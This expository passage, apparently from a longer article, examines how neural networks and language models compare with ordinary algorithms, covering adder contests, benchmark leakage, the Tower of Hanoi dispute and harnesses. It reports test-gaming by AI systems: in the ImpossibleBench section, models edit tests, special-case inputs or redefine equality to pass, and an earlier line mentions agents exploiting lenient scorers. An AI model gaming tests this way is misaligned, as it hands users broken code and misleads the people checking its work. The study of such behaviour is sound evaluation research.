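They also made training more reliable. At first, only about one seed in ten produced a working 75-parameter network. They then made sums with long carries much more common early in training and reduced their share on a fixed schedule. With this change, all three seeds they tried at 74 parameters worked, though three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. The extra training on long carries also makes the ten edge cases a weaker test, because they are the same kind of sum.

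### What the parameter count leaves out

The contest's rules leave much of a network's design out of the parameter count, so a small count can understate what the network contains. In Zarechnev and Claude's network, the ten digits are evenly spaced along an arc of a circle. Three trained parameters define the arc, whereas an ordinary table of digit codes would need 20. The arc also builds the digits' regular order into the network.

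The position codes also supply information, because they line up the columns without adding to the parameter count. In the 57-parameter network, digits in the same column of the two numbers and the answer share a code, and the designers fixed all ten codes in advance. Several hand-set entries use a position code that repeats every 19 places.

Contestants can also use one weight in several places. The 57-parameter network uses the same ten weights for three purposes, which would take 30 parameters with separate weights.

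The same network can therefore have very different parameter counts under different rules. The code of *TinyAdder*, the 36-parameter entry, leaves out weights that only copy a value, and it counts a weight once even if it sends the same value to many places. Its maker estimates that further changes and looser rules would reduce the count to 28, 22 or 12, and that some rules would allow almost any number.

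A rival contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, has a stricter count that includes frozen weights and most other stored numbers. The 57-parameter network has ten frozen values that would count there if the network stores them. But a designer could still avoid the count by writing a constant directly into the program text. The contest also checks that a program cannot secretly pass answers between the step that prepares the input and the step that reads the output. An entry needs only 9,900 correct answers out of 10,010, so it can pass even if it fails all ten edge cases.

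The AdderBoard test script reports accuracy and running time but not the number of parameters, so Ganesan's 10,010 correct answers confirm that the network adds but not that five is the correct parameter count. He also reports that agents in his project exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually at the first opportunity.

A fairer measure would be the length of everything needed to run the network, including the program that defines it. By that measure, none of these networks is likely to be smaller than a program for the column method, which takes a few lines of code. The contest is better evidence of how much of addition a designer can move from the weights into the architecture.

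### Computers built into transformers

People can also have a compiler calculate the weights. Tracr (2023) produces weights from programs in RASP, the language that mirrors a transformer's operations. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, describes this kind of compilation as still limited to small programs and few operations.

Another approach is to build an interpreter, a network with fixed weights that runs whatever program it receives. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, from 2023, describes a looped transformer that does this. Its only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. This is enough to write any program, though the programs become long.

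*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) increased this to 22 instructions and reduced the number of layers from ten to eight. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction. The first layer fetches it, the next two collect the numbers it needs, the fourth subtracts, the fifth stores the result, and the sixth and seventh choose the next instruction. The last layer rounds stored values back to −1 or 1 so that small errors don't build up. All 22 instructions use the same subtraction step with different inputs.

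That step consists of pairs of units like the ones that detect a carry. Turkcan proves that the step is correct and has also checked it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. We know how this network subtracts because the method was chosen before the weights were set. The network is limited by its memory, which in the standard version has room for 928 instructions and 64 eight-bit numbers.

The best-known network of this kind comes from the company Percepta. In March 2026, its *Field Notes* announced a computer inside a transformer that runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. According to Turkcan, the network has seven layers and contains an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple machine language into which C programs can be translated. It takes the program as input and writes out a record of every step.

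A long record would normally be slow to search, because attention compares each new symbol with everything before it. Percepta restricts attention to two dimensions. austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a blog post about the method, explains that each memory address becomes a point on a parabola. If address a has the point (a, a²) and the network wants address q, it can give each point the score:

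2qa − a² = q² − (a − q)²

The score is highest when a = q. Points on a parabola also lie in order along the curve, so a search can halve the remaining candidates at each step and find one entry among a million in about 20 comparisons.

Programmers who discussed the announcement online asked what the construction was for, since an ordinary processor runs the same program much faster and a language model can already call one. They also complained that the announcement didn't compare the construction with that alternative and gave no details of any training. Others replied that training could connect a fixed built-in program to the rest of a model's weights in whatever way was useful. That would be an advantage, but the construction alone doesn't show that training makes such connections.

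Later work gives an idea of how much extra computation it can take to run a program inside a neural network. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) discusses QwenPU, a processor built into a language model with four billion parameters. When QwenPU runs a tiny story-writing network with 260,000 parameters, the language model has to process about 53,000 tokens (pieces of text) for each token of the story. At two operations per parameter, that is about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations if all 53,000 tokens pass through the whole model. Running the tiny network directly takes about 520,000 operations per story token, roughly 800 million times fewer.

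Chawla and Dhiman avoid most of this computation by skipping the processor. They trained a small story-writing network whose sums stay within the range that the large model's 16-bit numbers can represent exactly, then compiled it into 40 extra layers. The combined model needs one token per character instead of about 25,000. In their tests, it wrote the same characters as the small network alone, but the restrictions made the small network worse at predicting text. The small network needs 1.145 bits per character on new stories, compared with 0.894 for the network that QwenPU runs.

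### Comparing with the best ordinary program

A comparison with an ordinary program should cover at least four things: whether the answers are right, which inputs the method accepts, how much computation each answer takes, and how much data is needed to build it. For addition, the program is better on all four. The programmer already knows the rule, so the program needs no examples.

The comparison is fairer when nobody knows the rule beforehand. In sparse parity, each input is a row of 50 bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of three particular bits are 1. The learner sees examples with answers and has to find which three bits matter, out of 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible choices.

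Expressing the answer is easy. If s is the sum of the three relevant bits, a hand-set network needs only three units:

relu(s) − 2 × relu(s − 1) + 2 × relu(s − 2)

This gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. All the difficulty lies in finding the right bits.

One program tries every choice. A wrong choice agrees with a random example half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 21 examples, the chance that any wrong choice is left is below 1%. The program makes about 39,000 checks, since it can drop a wrong choice after two checks on average.

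Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, takes even less computation. Each bit gets an unknown w that is 1 if the bit matters and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then shows whether a sum of these unknowns is odd or even. With four bits, the input 1100 with answer 1 means that w₁ + w₂ is odd. The input 0100 with answer 0 means that w₂ is 0, so w₁ must be 1. With 50 bits, 57 random examples are enough in more than 99% of cases. Solving the equations takes at most about 2,800 steps, each of which combines two equations.

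| Method | Examples needed | Work | If 25 of the 50 bits matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every choice | 21 | About 39,000 checks | About 10¹⁴ choices |
| Gaussian elimination | 57 | At most 2,800 row steps | No change |

Neural networks can learn sparse parity too. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then suddenly jumps. The number of training steps needed grows rapidly with the number of relevant bits. No single bit or pair of bits helps predict the answer, so training has almost no signal to learn from at first. Theorists have proved that methods that learn only from averages over many examples can't do much better. Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it combines individual examples exactly.

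Because the method is exact, a single wrong equation can spoil the solution. If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance that 57 examples are all correct is about 1 in 400. Trying every choice still works, because with 100 examples the right choice agrees with about 90, while the best wrong one typically agrees with about 70. Nobody knows a fast method for large noisy parities, and some encryption schemes rely on this.

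A network that learns a sparse parity without noise has solved a problem that an ordinary program can solve in a fraction of a second. Learning one with noise and many relevant bits would be remarkable. Researchers need to say which version they used and compare the network with the best method for that version.

### A greedy method against graph networks

A weak baseline can make a neural network look much better than it is. In 2022, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber published a method for finding large independent sets with graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph (a set of points joined by links). An independent set is a group of points with no link between any two of them, and finding the largest one is hard in general. The researchers wrote that their method matched or beat existing solvers and could handle millions of points.

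Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) tested this claim against a very simple program. It picks a point with the fewest remaining neighbours, adds it to the set, deletes it and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats. In a chain of five points, it can take one end, then the middle, then the other end, which gives the largest set possible. On the same kind of random graphs, this greedy program found larger independent sets than the neural network. With a million points, it was also about 10,000 times faster.

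Schuetz and colleagues replied to this and to a similar criticism about another task. They argued that greedy methods do especially well on graphs with few links, that their own method covers many different problems, and that improved versions of it gave better results. Generality counts in the method's favour, but it doesn't support the claim about existing solvers, because anyone with this particular problem can use the greedy program.

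In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) compared several newer AI methods running on graphics processors with KaMIS, a conventional solver running on a single ordinary processor. The AI methods did not beat KaMIS on standard types of graph and often did worse. Some did about as well as the greedy program. Wu and colleagues also found that one of the networks chose its points in an order similar to the greedy program's. Comparing a network with a baseline can therefore suggest what the network has learned, as well as show how well it performs.

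The size of Ganesan's improvement also depends on the baseline. His agents worked on routing for quantum computers, where a program inserts extra operations so that the parts that need to interact become neighbours. They reduced the extra operations by 82% compared with SABRE, a widely used program, from 68,559 to 12,087. The reduction was 29%, from 13,044 to 9,312, on the 15 circuits where he could compare with the best published result.

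### Fewer operations, more time

A comparison also depends on what the researchers count. In *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020), Li, Gimeno, Kohli and Vinyals trained a network to sort by choosing one operation at a time, such as swapping two items. They first had it imitate a conventional sorting program, then rewarded it for using fewer operations. It sorted correctly at every size they tested and used fewer operations than several hand-written methods, including quicksort.

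Quicksort is popular because it is fast on real computers, but other methods need fewer comparisons. For 1,000 items in random order, basic quicksort makes about 11,000 comparisons on average, while merge sort never needs more than 9,000. No comparison-based method can guarantee fewer than 8,530. Li and colleagues also counted other operations, so these figures aren't directly comparable with theirs. Still, the figures show that beating quicksort on a count of operations is a modest standard.

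The count also leaves out the computation needed to decide what to do next. Quicksort uses one or two machine instructions per decision, while even a neural network with only 10,000 weights would use about 20,000 arithmetic operations. The network would therefore do more work overall, even if it saved a few thousand swaps.

Counting operations makes sense if each one is slow or expensive. For example, when people rank essays by comparing two at a time, each comparison takes minutes, so the time the network takes to run would hardly matter. Counting them also makes sense if someone can turn the network's choices into an ordinary program that runs without the network.

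### Algorithms that AI systems have found

In that last case, the network finds an algorithm for others to use. This is a different achievement from carrying one out and needs a different test. The network can propose thousands of wrong methods as long as someone can check the one it finally finds, whereas a network that adds must get every future sum right.

Multiplication of complex numbers shows how such a check works. The product of a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, which can be computed with three multiplications instead of four because ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. The three products needed are ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d). Anyone can verify this for all numbers by expanding the brackets, regardless of who or what thought of it.

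Multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers, allows similar savings. The usual method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49. In 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which treated the search for such methods as a game, found one that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. For 5 × 5 matrices in the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor lowered the record from 98 to 96, and within a week the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer found a method that takes 95.

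AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, has language models rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. In 2025 it found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Abraham Waksman had published a method with 46 in 1970, but it works only if xy always equals yx. Order matters when multiplying matrices, so his method can't be used when each entry is itself a matrix, which is the most important use. AlphaEvolve's record is for methods without this restriction.

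AlphaEvolve's method, applied repeatedly to matrices with 1,024 rows, needs 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's. At first it offered no gain for ordinary numbers, because it uses complex multiplications, each of which takes three ordinary ones. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic then derived a version that doesn't need complex numbers. People could check and improve AlphaEvolve's result without knowing about the language models that produced it.

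DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) searched for short sequences of machine instructions that sort a few items. For three items, it found a sequence of 17 instructions, one fewer than the best known sequence it was compared with. Testing can prove such a program correct, because its behaviour depends only on the order of the items, and three items have just 13 possible orders, counting ties. A widely used C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines. DeepMind reported speed gains of up to 70% for very short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items. Cassio Neri soon published another routine for three items in a note called *Shorter and Faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

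These systems improved on published human results, some of which had stood for decades, and people then improved on some of the systems' results. Such comparisons are reliable only if the earlier record is correct, and checking it takes work. In one of Ganesan's three runs without human help, a second AI agent rejected a task because the record cited in it was out of date.

Ganesan also has a procedure for checking results when an AI system writes the test itself. A fixed program runs the test on cases with known outcomes, an agent tries to find wrong solutions that the test accepts, and another agent checks the final answer without seeing the test. All three runs only equalled the existing records. One run produced a sorting network (a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps) for 31 items with 180 steps, the same number as the record. In one run the score rewarded the wrong direction, and none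 of the checks caught the error. For his other results, including the five-parameter adder, Ganesan chose the problems and wrote the tests with an AI assistant, and updated the agents' notes between sessions.

### Why train a network on a solved task?

Most networks in the earlier sections learned tasks that a good program could already do. They are poor tools for those tasks, but researchers rarely trained them to be used as tools. A known algorithm gives researchers the right answer for every input, a list of rare cases to test, and intermediate steps to look for inside the network. Charton needed these to show that his networks relied on a short list of divisors.

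The maker of the 36-parameter adder gives another reason. He could calculate weights for addition but has no idea how to do so for poetry. People use training for tasks like that, where nobody can write the program and there is much less to check the result against. Arithmetic shows whether training tends to find a shortcut or a general rule when both are possible.

Hand-set weights make such experiments more informative. If training fails even though suitable weights exist, the training method or the examples must be the cause, and a larger network may not help. If nobody can find suitable weights, the network's design may be the cause, and a proof that none exist would confirm this.

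A match with a known program is weaker evidence if the designers used that program to build the network. Zarechnev and Claude supplied the order of the digits, the alignment of the columns and extra practice with long carries. Their network had to learn how to combine these parts into correct sums. Van Rossem and Saxe supplied nothing specific to parity except the examples, and their network learned the two-state machine. Parity takes one line of code, but their result is better evidence of what training can discover than a perfect score from a network with most of the method built in.

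## Language models that write out steps or use tools

Large language models are harder to test than the small networks above, because outsiders rarely know what data the models trained on. A tester who holds back part of a table can't be sure the model hasn't already seen it. The model can also write out a chain of thought (intermediate steps before its answer), which lets it do more steps in sequence than a single pass through the network allows, and many models can run programs. A right answer may therefore come from memory, from steps the model wrote out, or from a computer running its code.

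### Leaked test items

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing models. Many benchmarks are public, and developers gather training text from the web, so problems and their answers can leak into the training data. Memorising the answers takes little of a large model's capacity. A thousand 10-digit answers need about 33,000 bits, or about 9,000 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, and large models have billions of parameters.

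Outsiders can hardly ever inspect a model's training data, so it is hard for them to prove that test problems leaked into it, but comparing scores can suggest a leak. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. People scored higher on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, but the models scored lower. A leak of the 2024 problems would explain this, though the paper calls it only a possibility.

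One remedy is to generate new problems for every test. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) does this for 44 kinds of task, from adding lists of numbers to sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. Each task has an adjustable size, such as the number of disks or empty cells. For puzzles, a conventional solver finds every right answer, so a model gets credit for any of them.

The program also leaves out problems whose solutions are too long for the model to write. It allows about 12 tokens for each Hanoi move, so the 255 moves for 8 disks take about 3,060 tokens. Srivastava and colleagues treat 8 disks as a safe limit for a model that can write 32,000 tokens, because its reasoning also uses some of those tokens.

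They put the number of possible problems at more than 10¹⁵ per task. Even if the training data contained 10¹² of them, a new problem would match one with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. But for two of the hard tasks, their own examples give only a lower bound of 10¹² problems, and with that number the same calculation allows a probability of up to 1. Many of the problems are also near copies of each other. Naming the three pegs of a Hanoi puzzle with different letters gives 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 versions with essentially the same solution. Since the program is public and the main results all use the same random seed, anyone can regenerate those exact problems and train on them, so a later test needs a new seed.

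Testing a model on new problems prevents it from remembering the answers, but it can still use shortcuts. Charton's networks, too, had almost certainly never seen their test pairs. When Srivastava and colleagues trained five models on 66,000 of their problems and tested them on problems generated with a different seed, scores rose by 27–38% on the easy and medium tasks and by 10–15% on the hard ones. They count learning a general method from similar problems as genuine learning, but we can't tell from the higher scores alone whether the models learned a method or a shortcut.

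Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models, the newest of which was GPT-5. They also tested four of the models with and without tools (a calculator, a program runner and web search).

| Model | All tasks, no tools | All tasks, with tools | Hard tasks, no tools | Hard tasks, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 83.6% | 50.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 81.7% | 41.4% | 69.3% |
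| GPT-5-nano | 38.1% | 82.0% | 22.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1% | 74.3% | 42.1% | 61.2% |

GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, scores nearly as high as the largest when both have tools, but 29 points lower when neither does. Tool access also affects the ranking. The main results list GPT-5 with tools, ahead of the best open model, GPT-OSS-120B. Without tools, GPT-5 scores below GPT-OSS-120B, which reached 76.0%, apparently also without tools.

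Srivastava and colleagues also report that models scoring over 90% on GSM8K, a public set of school word problems, got only about 50% on comparable new tasks. They take this as a sign that public benchmarks overstate ability. But their chart compares public benchmarks with their hard tasks, which include sudoku and logic puzzles, so scores may have dropped because the tasks were harder, not because the public problems had leaked into the training data. A fairer test would keep the GSM8K problems and change only the names and numbers.

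### Four puzzles and a collapse

For similar reasons, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used puzzles of adjustable size to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a pile of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
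| Checker jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for 3 pairs and a boat for 2 |
| Blocks world | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

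They collected 25 answers from each model at each size, allowed most models up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and checked every move with a simulator. A single illegal move made the answer wrong.

Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and beyond some size both kinds scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. The reasoning models mostly failed at river crossing with only 3 pairs. Shortly before the collapse, they began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were far below the token limit.

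In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put a procedure for solving Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping in the prompt. The models did no better, and their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble both finding a solution and carrying out logical steps.

For Hanoi, we would expect this if the models already knew the rule. Supplying a rule helps a model that lacks it, but does little for one that makes mistakes in applying it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that checker jumping, which is probably less familiar to the models, gave the same result. But the procedure they supplied for it is a search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, which can take many more steps to write out than the solution itself.

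The form of the rule may matter for Hanoi too. To move n disks, the supplied recursive procedure moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. Following it requires keeping track of several unfinished subtasks at once. Another rule produces the same moves with much less to remember. It alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cyclic order and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A model that fails with the recursive procedure might still be able to follow this one.

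### The replies and a re-test

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections:

- **Output limits.** At about 10 tokens per move, Hanoi with 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks take about 82,000. A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the second solution, though one limited to 100,000 can.
- **Unsolvable puzzles.** River crossing has no solution for 6 or more pairs with a boat for 3, but the models still got zero for those cases.
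- **Programs.** When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, most answers were correct and took under 5,000 tokens. His footnote admits that he ran only a small number of trials.

The reply spread widely, and Lawsen later explained that he had written it as a joke. Shin (2025), who had first taken it for serious research, links to Lawsen's account, *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*, and Kellogg (2025) quotes part of it in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*. Lawsen had meant the satire to be obvious, but he realised that he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about that quality. According to the news site The Decoder, he described the reply as full of errors. Claude Opus, a language model, had written most of it.

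Even if Lawsen was joking, that doesn't affect whether a puzzle has a solution. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped river crossing with 6 or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. Their results still include the failures on river crossing with 3 pairs and Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks.

Output limits can't explain those failures, because the 255 moves for 8 disks take only about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50, so the models were making mistakes early in the answer. This counts against Lawsen's suggestion that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long.

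*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both disputed puzzles, with 10 trials for each size. For Hanoi, the model had to give only a few moves per request, and each new request started from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and had trouble from 4 disks. In most trials, they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

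Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the puzzle's complexity, not the length of the answer. Their experiment makes output limits an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out occasional mistakes. The model still has to make 255 correct moves in total, even when the work is divided into short requests. With a 1% chance of a mistake on each move, it would solve the whole puzzle only 8% of the time and would fail all ten trials in 45% of experiments.

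The river crossing results were very different when the tests included only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for 4, and had the most trouble with 5 pairs and a boat for 3. The larger puzzle is easier because a boat for 4 holds two pairs, so one pair can ferry the other 99 across, one pair at a time, without separating any actor from their agent. This takes 99 trips over and 98 back, or 197 crossings, which repeat a simple pattern. With a boat for 3, the pairs have to split up, and few sequences of crossings are safe.

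The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. Similarly, in BeyondBench's puzzles where letters stand for digits, GPT-OSS's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words give more clues.

### What one slip in a thousand does

If a model gets each of M moves right with probability r, independently of the others, it gets them all right with probability P = rᴹ, as with the long sums earlier.

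The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 1,023 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve it with probability 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. A model can therefore have the right rule and still fail most of the time.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97.5% |
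| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

The fall looks sudden partly because each extra disk more than doubles the number of moves. Since M becomes 2M + 1, the probability of success with one more disk is:

P(n + 1) = r × P(n)²

A model that solves 50% of puzzles at one size should therefore solve about 25% at the next size, then 6%, then 0.4%. A chart of success rate against the number of disks would show a collapse even though the reliability of each move never changed.

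This formula can also be used to check whether a constant error rate per move explains the Apple results. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, solved 18.2% of its 8-disk puzzles and none with 9 disks. An 8-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, so that success rate implies it got 99.3% of moves right. At the same accuracy, it should solve only about 3% of 9-disk puzzles, and 25 attempts would all fail 43% of the time. A constant error rate therefore fits this collapse well.

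Random slips at a constant rate per move don't fit Claude's results. According to Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, the Apple chart shows Claude solving just under 80% of 7-disk puzzles and almost no 8-disk puzzles. An 80% success rate over 127 moves implies about one slip every 570 moves. At that rate, Claude would still have solved about 64% of 8-disk puzzles. A first error around move 40 or 50 suggests a slip about every 50 moves, more than ten times as often. Claude's reliability per move must have dropped when the puzzle grew by one disk.

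A possible reason is that the models wrote out less of their working on large puzzles. Lawsen notes that they went straight to the list of moves without recording every intermediate position. The model then has to work out where the disks are from all the moves so far, which probably makes mistakes more likely. This explanation would also fit the shorter chains of thought near the collapse, but nobody in this dispute tested it directly.

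### Telling a missing rule from slips

The final score alone can't separate a model that lacks the rule from one that has it and slips. Several further checks can help:

| Check | If the rule is missing or wrong | If the model slips |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a single move from many different positions | Errors concentrate on certain kinds of position | Errors are rare and scattered |
| Repeat the same puzzle | The first error tends to come at the same point | The first error comes at different points |
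| Take a majority vote on each move | Little improvement | Large improvement |
| Supply the rule | Improvement, if the model can follow it | Little change |
| Start from an unusual position or rename the pegs | Accuracy may collapse | Little change |

Suppose a model makes three separate attempts at each move, each right 99.9% of the time, and takes the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. All 1,023 moves of ten-disk Hanoi would then be right 99.7% of the time, compared with 36% without voting. This works only if the errors are independent. If the attempts share a wrong rule, they will tend to make the same mistake and voting won't help, just as averaging did not help the Neural GPU with long carries.

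Accuracy on single moves can also be used to predict how often a model should solve the full puzzle. If a model gets 99.9% of single moves right but solves far fewer than the predicted 36% of ten-disk puzzles, something gets worse over the course of a long answer. The looped transformers discussed earlier had this problem. They could still apply each relation, but their record of the current item had deteriorated.

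Language models normally choose each token partly at random. To test whether this caused the mistakes, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 again with the randomness switched off. It solved no Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 8 disks, fewer than with random choices, so random sampling is probably not the main cause of the collapse. But a model can still make mistakes when it always picks the most likely token. Hanoi with 8 disks is also always the same puzzle, so without randomness, repeated runs should give almost the same answer, and 25 runs provide little more evidence than one.

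The position of the first error gives mixed evidence. With 10 disks, Claude's first error often came around move 100, but with 12 disks it came before move 50. If the chance of a slip were the same at every move, the first error would come equally late on average in both puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues take the earlier errors in the larger puzzle as a sign that the models don't apply a consistent procedure. In BeyondBench, ordinary models typically made their first error at step 23 of the 127 in a 7-disk puzzle, and reasoning models at step 89. So chains of thought help models get further before making an error, but the difference doesn't show whether they improve the rule a model follows or the reliability of each step.

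All these measurements come from models released by 2025. Developers have since released much stronger ones, so the sizes at which models collapse are out of date. The calculation applies to any model, but it requires measuring each new model's reliability per move.

### Knowing, executing and programming

The Hanoi dispute involves three abilities that need separate tests. Knowing the algorithm here means being able to give the right next move from any position. Executing it means making thousands of correct moves in a row. Programming it means writing code for another machine to run.

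The 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows most clearly the difference between programming a solution and executing it. The solution takes 32,767 moves, so a model with 99.9% reliability per move would have practically no chance of writing them all out correctly. But a program needs only a few lines, and a computer can run it to produce every move. Lawsen's test is therefore evidence that models could program the solution, but not that they could execute it. Shojaee and colleagues point out that solutions to such well-known puzzles are probably in the training data, so the models may have recalled the program. A better test would change the puzzle's rules so that it requires a new program.

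Shojaee and colleagues kept tools out of their experiments. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asks why we should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots can run programs and access the internet.

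Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. Someone who needs the moves for a 15-disk puzzle should use the program, and the whole system deserves credit for solving it. Someone who wants to know whether the network itself can carry out a long procedure has to test it without tools. In BeyondBench, GPT-5-nano's overall score of 82.0% measures the system, and its score of 38.1% measures the model without tools.

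Unlike a list of moves, a program can also be proved correct for problems of any size, as with the programs extracted from small networks.

### Programs that only pass the tests

People usually judge a model's program by running tests. A model that can see the tests may write a program that passes them without doing the task. For example, the program may be a small lookup table of the expected answers.

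On an ordinary benchmark, a program that uses a shortcut to pass the tests can look just like a correct one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) distinguishes the two by changing the tests so that they contradict the task. For example, if the task is to recognise prime numbers, a changed test might require the program to say that 7 is not prime. A correct program fails this test, so any program that passes must contain a shortcut, such as an extra line that answers "no" whenever the input is 7.

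ImpossibleBench alters the tests in two benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, which contains short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which contains repairs to real software with many files. The "one-off" versions change a single expected answer. The "conflicting" versions keep the original test and add a copy with a different answer, so that no ordinary program can pass both. The instructions tell the models to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong.

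GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The models used four main methods:

- They edited the tests.
- They added special cases for the tested inputs.
- They redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.
- They counted how often a function had run and returned a different answer each time.

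GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used all four methods on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The Claude models mostly edited the tests.

The results depended heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. The loosest instructions were to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which is impossible, so a pass there partly reflects a contradictory request. Giving GPT-5 a way to report a faulty task and stop reduced its pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought pass rates close to zero, but also lowered scores on the original benchmark.

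GPT-5's 76% pass rate on impossible tasks shows that passing visible tests is weak evidence of a correct program. Passing hidden tests, with inputs chosen to cover rare cases, is much better evidence. The 76% rate doesn't mean that 76% of GPT-5's passes on the normal benchmark are shortcuts, because normal tasks have a correct solution that it may well find.

### The software around the model

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes, runs its tools and collects its answers. It includes the instructions, the tools and the option to stop. A benchmark score always measures the model and the harness together.

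Even a small change to the harness can alter a score. Zhong and colleagues let models submit up to 10 times and told them which tests had failed. This raised the average score on the original SWE-bench from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the average pass rate on the conflicting version from 33% to 38%.

To compare two models, a tester should therefore run both in the same harness. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of long puzzles in a standard harness and nearly all of them in one that manages the model's notes better. The 60% score can be fairly compared with other models' scores in the standard harness, but it doesn't mean the model can't solve the remaining puzzles.

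When two harnesses differ in several ways, researchers can't tell from their scores which difference mattered. They therefore remove or replace one part at a time and measure the score again, which is called an ablation. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published by ARC Prize in August 2025, uses ablations to examine the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network with 27 million parameters from the Singapore company Sapient. ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks and is a different organisation from the Alignment Research Center.

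HRM's makers reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, the first of these benchmarks. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The makers attributed HRM's success to its brain-inspired design, which combines a slow planning part with a fast working part. ARC Prize first ran HRM on 100 hidden tasks, where it scored only 32%, but ARC Prize would have expected about 10% or less if HRM had merely been fitted to the public tasks.

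ARC Prize then tested the parts of the system separately:

| Change | Effect on the public tasks |
|---|---|
| Replace the two-part design with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Score within about 5 points of HRM's |
| Let the network revise its answer once instead of not at all | Gain of 13 points |
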